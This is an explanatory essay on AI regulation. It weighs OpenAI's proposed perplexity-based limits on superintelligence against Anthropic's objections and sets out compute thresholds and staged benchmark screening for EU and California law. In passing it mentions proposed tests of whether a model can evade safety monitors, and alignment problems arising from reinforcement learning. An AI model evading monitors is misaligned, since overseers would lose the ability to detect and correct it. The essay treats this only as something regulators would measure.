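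On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as the shared measure, calling it their "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

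Better algorithms would weaken a perplexity threshold much less than a training-compute threshold. If a developer finds a more efficient way to pre-train a model, the compute falls but the perplexity does not rise, so the perplexity threshold still applies. Developers can also measure perplexity during pre-training, before there is a finished model to test.

But the limits would need frequent attention. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate, going from 0.76 to 0.70 takes less than five months, which is less time than the EU would realistically need to adopt a disputed delegated act. At the older rate, it would take almost three years. The acceleration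 may be partly a measurement effect, as Toby Ord suspects, and OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on a small amount of text.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main one is that it does not account for reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent improvement.

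The next table shows the figures behind his argument, as reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Their scores rose from 130 to 140 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while loss stayed almost the same. Kaplan's argument is convincing, even though it comes from a competitor and relies on his own company's scores, because OpenAI's loss figures also support it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's models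 hardly improved on this measure in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights Anthropic's concern that a limit on loss would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems, or to use the waiting time to find better training methods. A limit on pre-training compute alone would create a similar incentive, which the EU reduces by counting reinforcement learning towards its threshold.

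Comparing loss across companies would also be difficult. OpenAI measured loss on text from its own codebase, while Anthropic used different data and units. Models also divide text into tokens differently, which changes the average loss per token. A regulator could give every developer the same private text and measure the loss per character, but it would need access to models before post-training and would have to keep the text out of every developer's training data.

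According to Faisal, Kaplan proposes using several measures instead of one: a capability score taken after post-training, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the figures. These measures would give a fuller picture than loss does, but they would be much harder to verify.

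### Combining a compute filter with tests

Training compute and capability tests fail in different cases, so a law that uses both can correct some of the errors of each.

| Type of model | Compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP | General capability score with a cut-off at the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Large model still in training | Catches it, because the developer knows the planned compute | Misses it until tests are possible |
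| Large model with weak abilities | Catches it unnecessarily | Supports a rebuttal |
| Small model that matches the frontier | Misses it | Catches it, if somebody runs the tests |
| Small model with an older but dangerous ability | Misses it | Misses it |
| Specialised biology model | Usually misses it | Usually misses it |

The small model with an older ability shows that legislators can't use a general score to decide whether the law should cover only frontier models or every model above a fixed level of ability. If they want to cover the frontier, as the EU's definition requires, the regulator can raise the cut-off with each generation of models. If they want to cover every model above a fixed level, they could leave the cut-off where it is. Unlike a fixed compute threshold, a fixed cut-off wouldn't weaken as training became more efficient, provided that the tests stayed comparable, but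 it would cover more models every year.

Specialised models need tests for the specific dangers they pose. Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) recommend reserving the most rigorous and expensive safety evaluations for models that reach a capability threshold or are intended for high-risk fields. The second condition would cover a biology model with a low general score, but only if the regulator knew the model existed.

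Finding candidates is the hardest part for the regulator, because providers below the compute threshold have no automatic reason to come forward. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest testing in stages to save money. The first stage drops models that score below 65% on MMLU-Pro, and the second drops those that score below 40% on GPQA-Diamond or 45% on MATH. Of their 33 models, 14 would remain after the first stage and 11 after the second, including all nine that scored at least as high as GPT-4o. But R1 would drop out at the first stage because of its failed test run, so the regulator should repeat any test that gives an implausibly low score.

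Such screening is affordable. As a rule of thumb, Hobbhahn and colleagues consider a benchmark too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days. Even at those limits, running MMLU-Pro on all 324 models that Epoch AI knew to be above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025 would cost $324,000 and take one person about four and a half years. The true cost should be much lower, because staff could reuse the software and most providers run this test anyway. The regulator could download and test open-weight models without asking anyone, but it would need developers' cooperation, or a legal power to demand access, to test models that companies use only internally.

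The case for a second way to bring models under the law may soon be strongest in the United States. Faisal reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. If that unconfirmed figure is right, California's law does not cover them. In the EU, any of them trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would still exceed the threshold, and the Commission could designate the rest.
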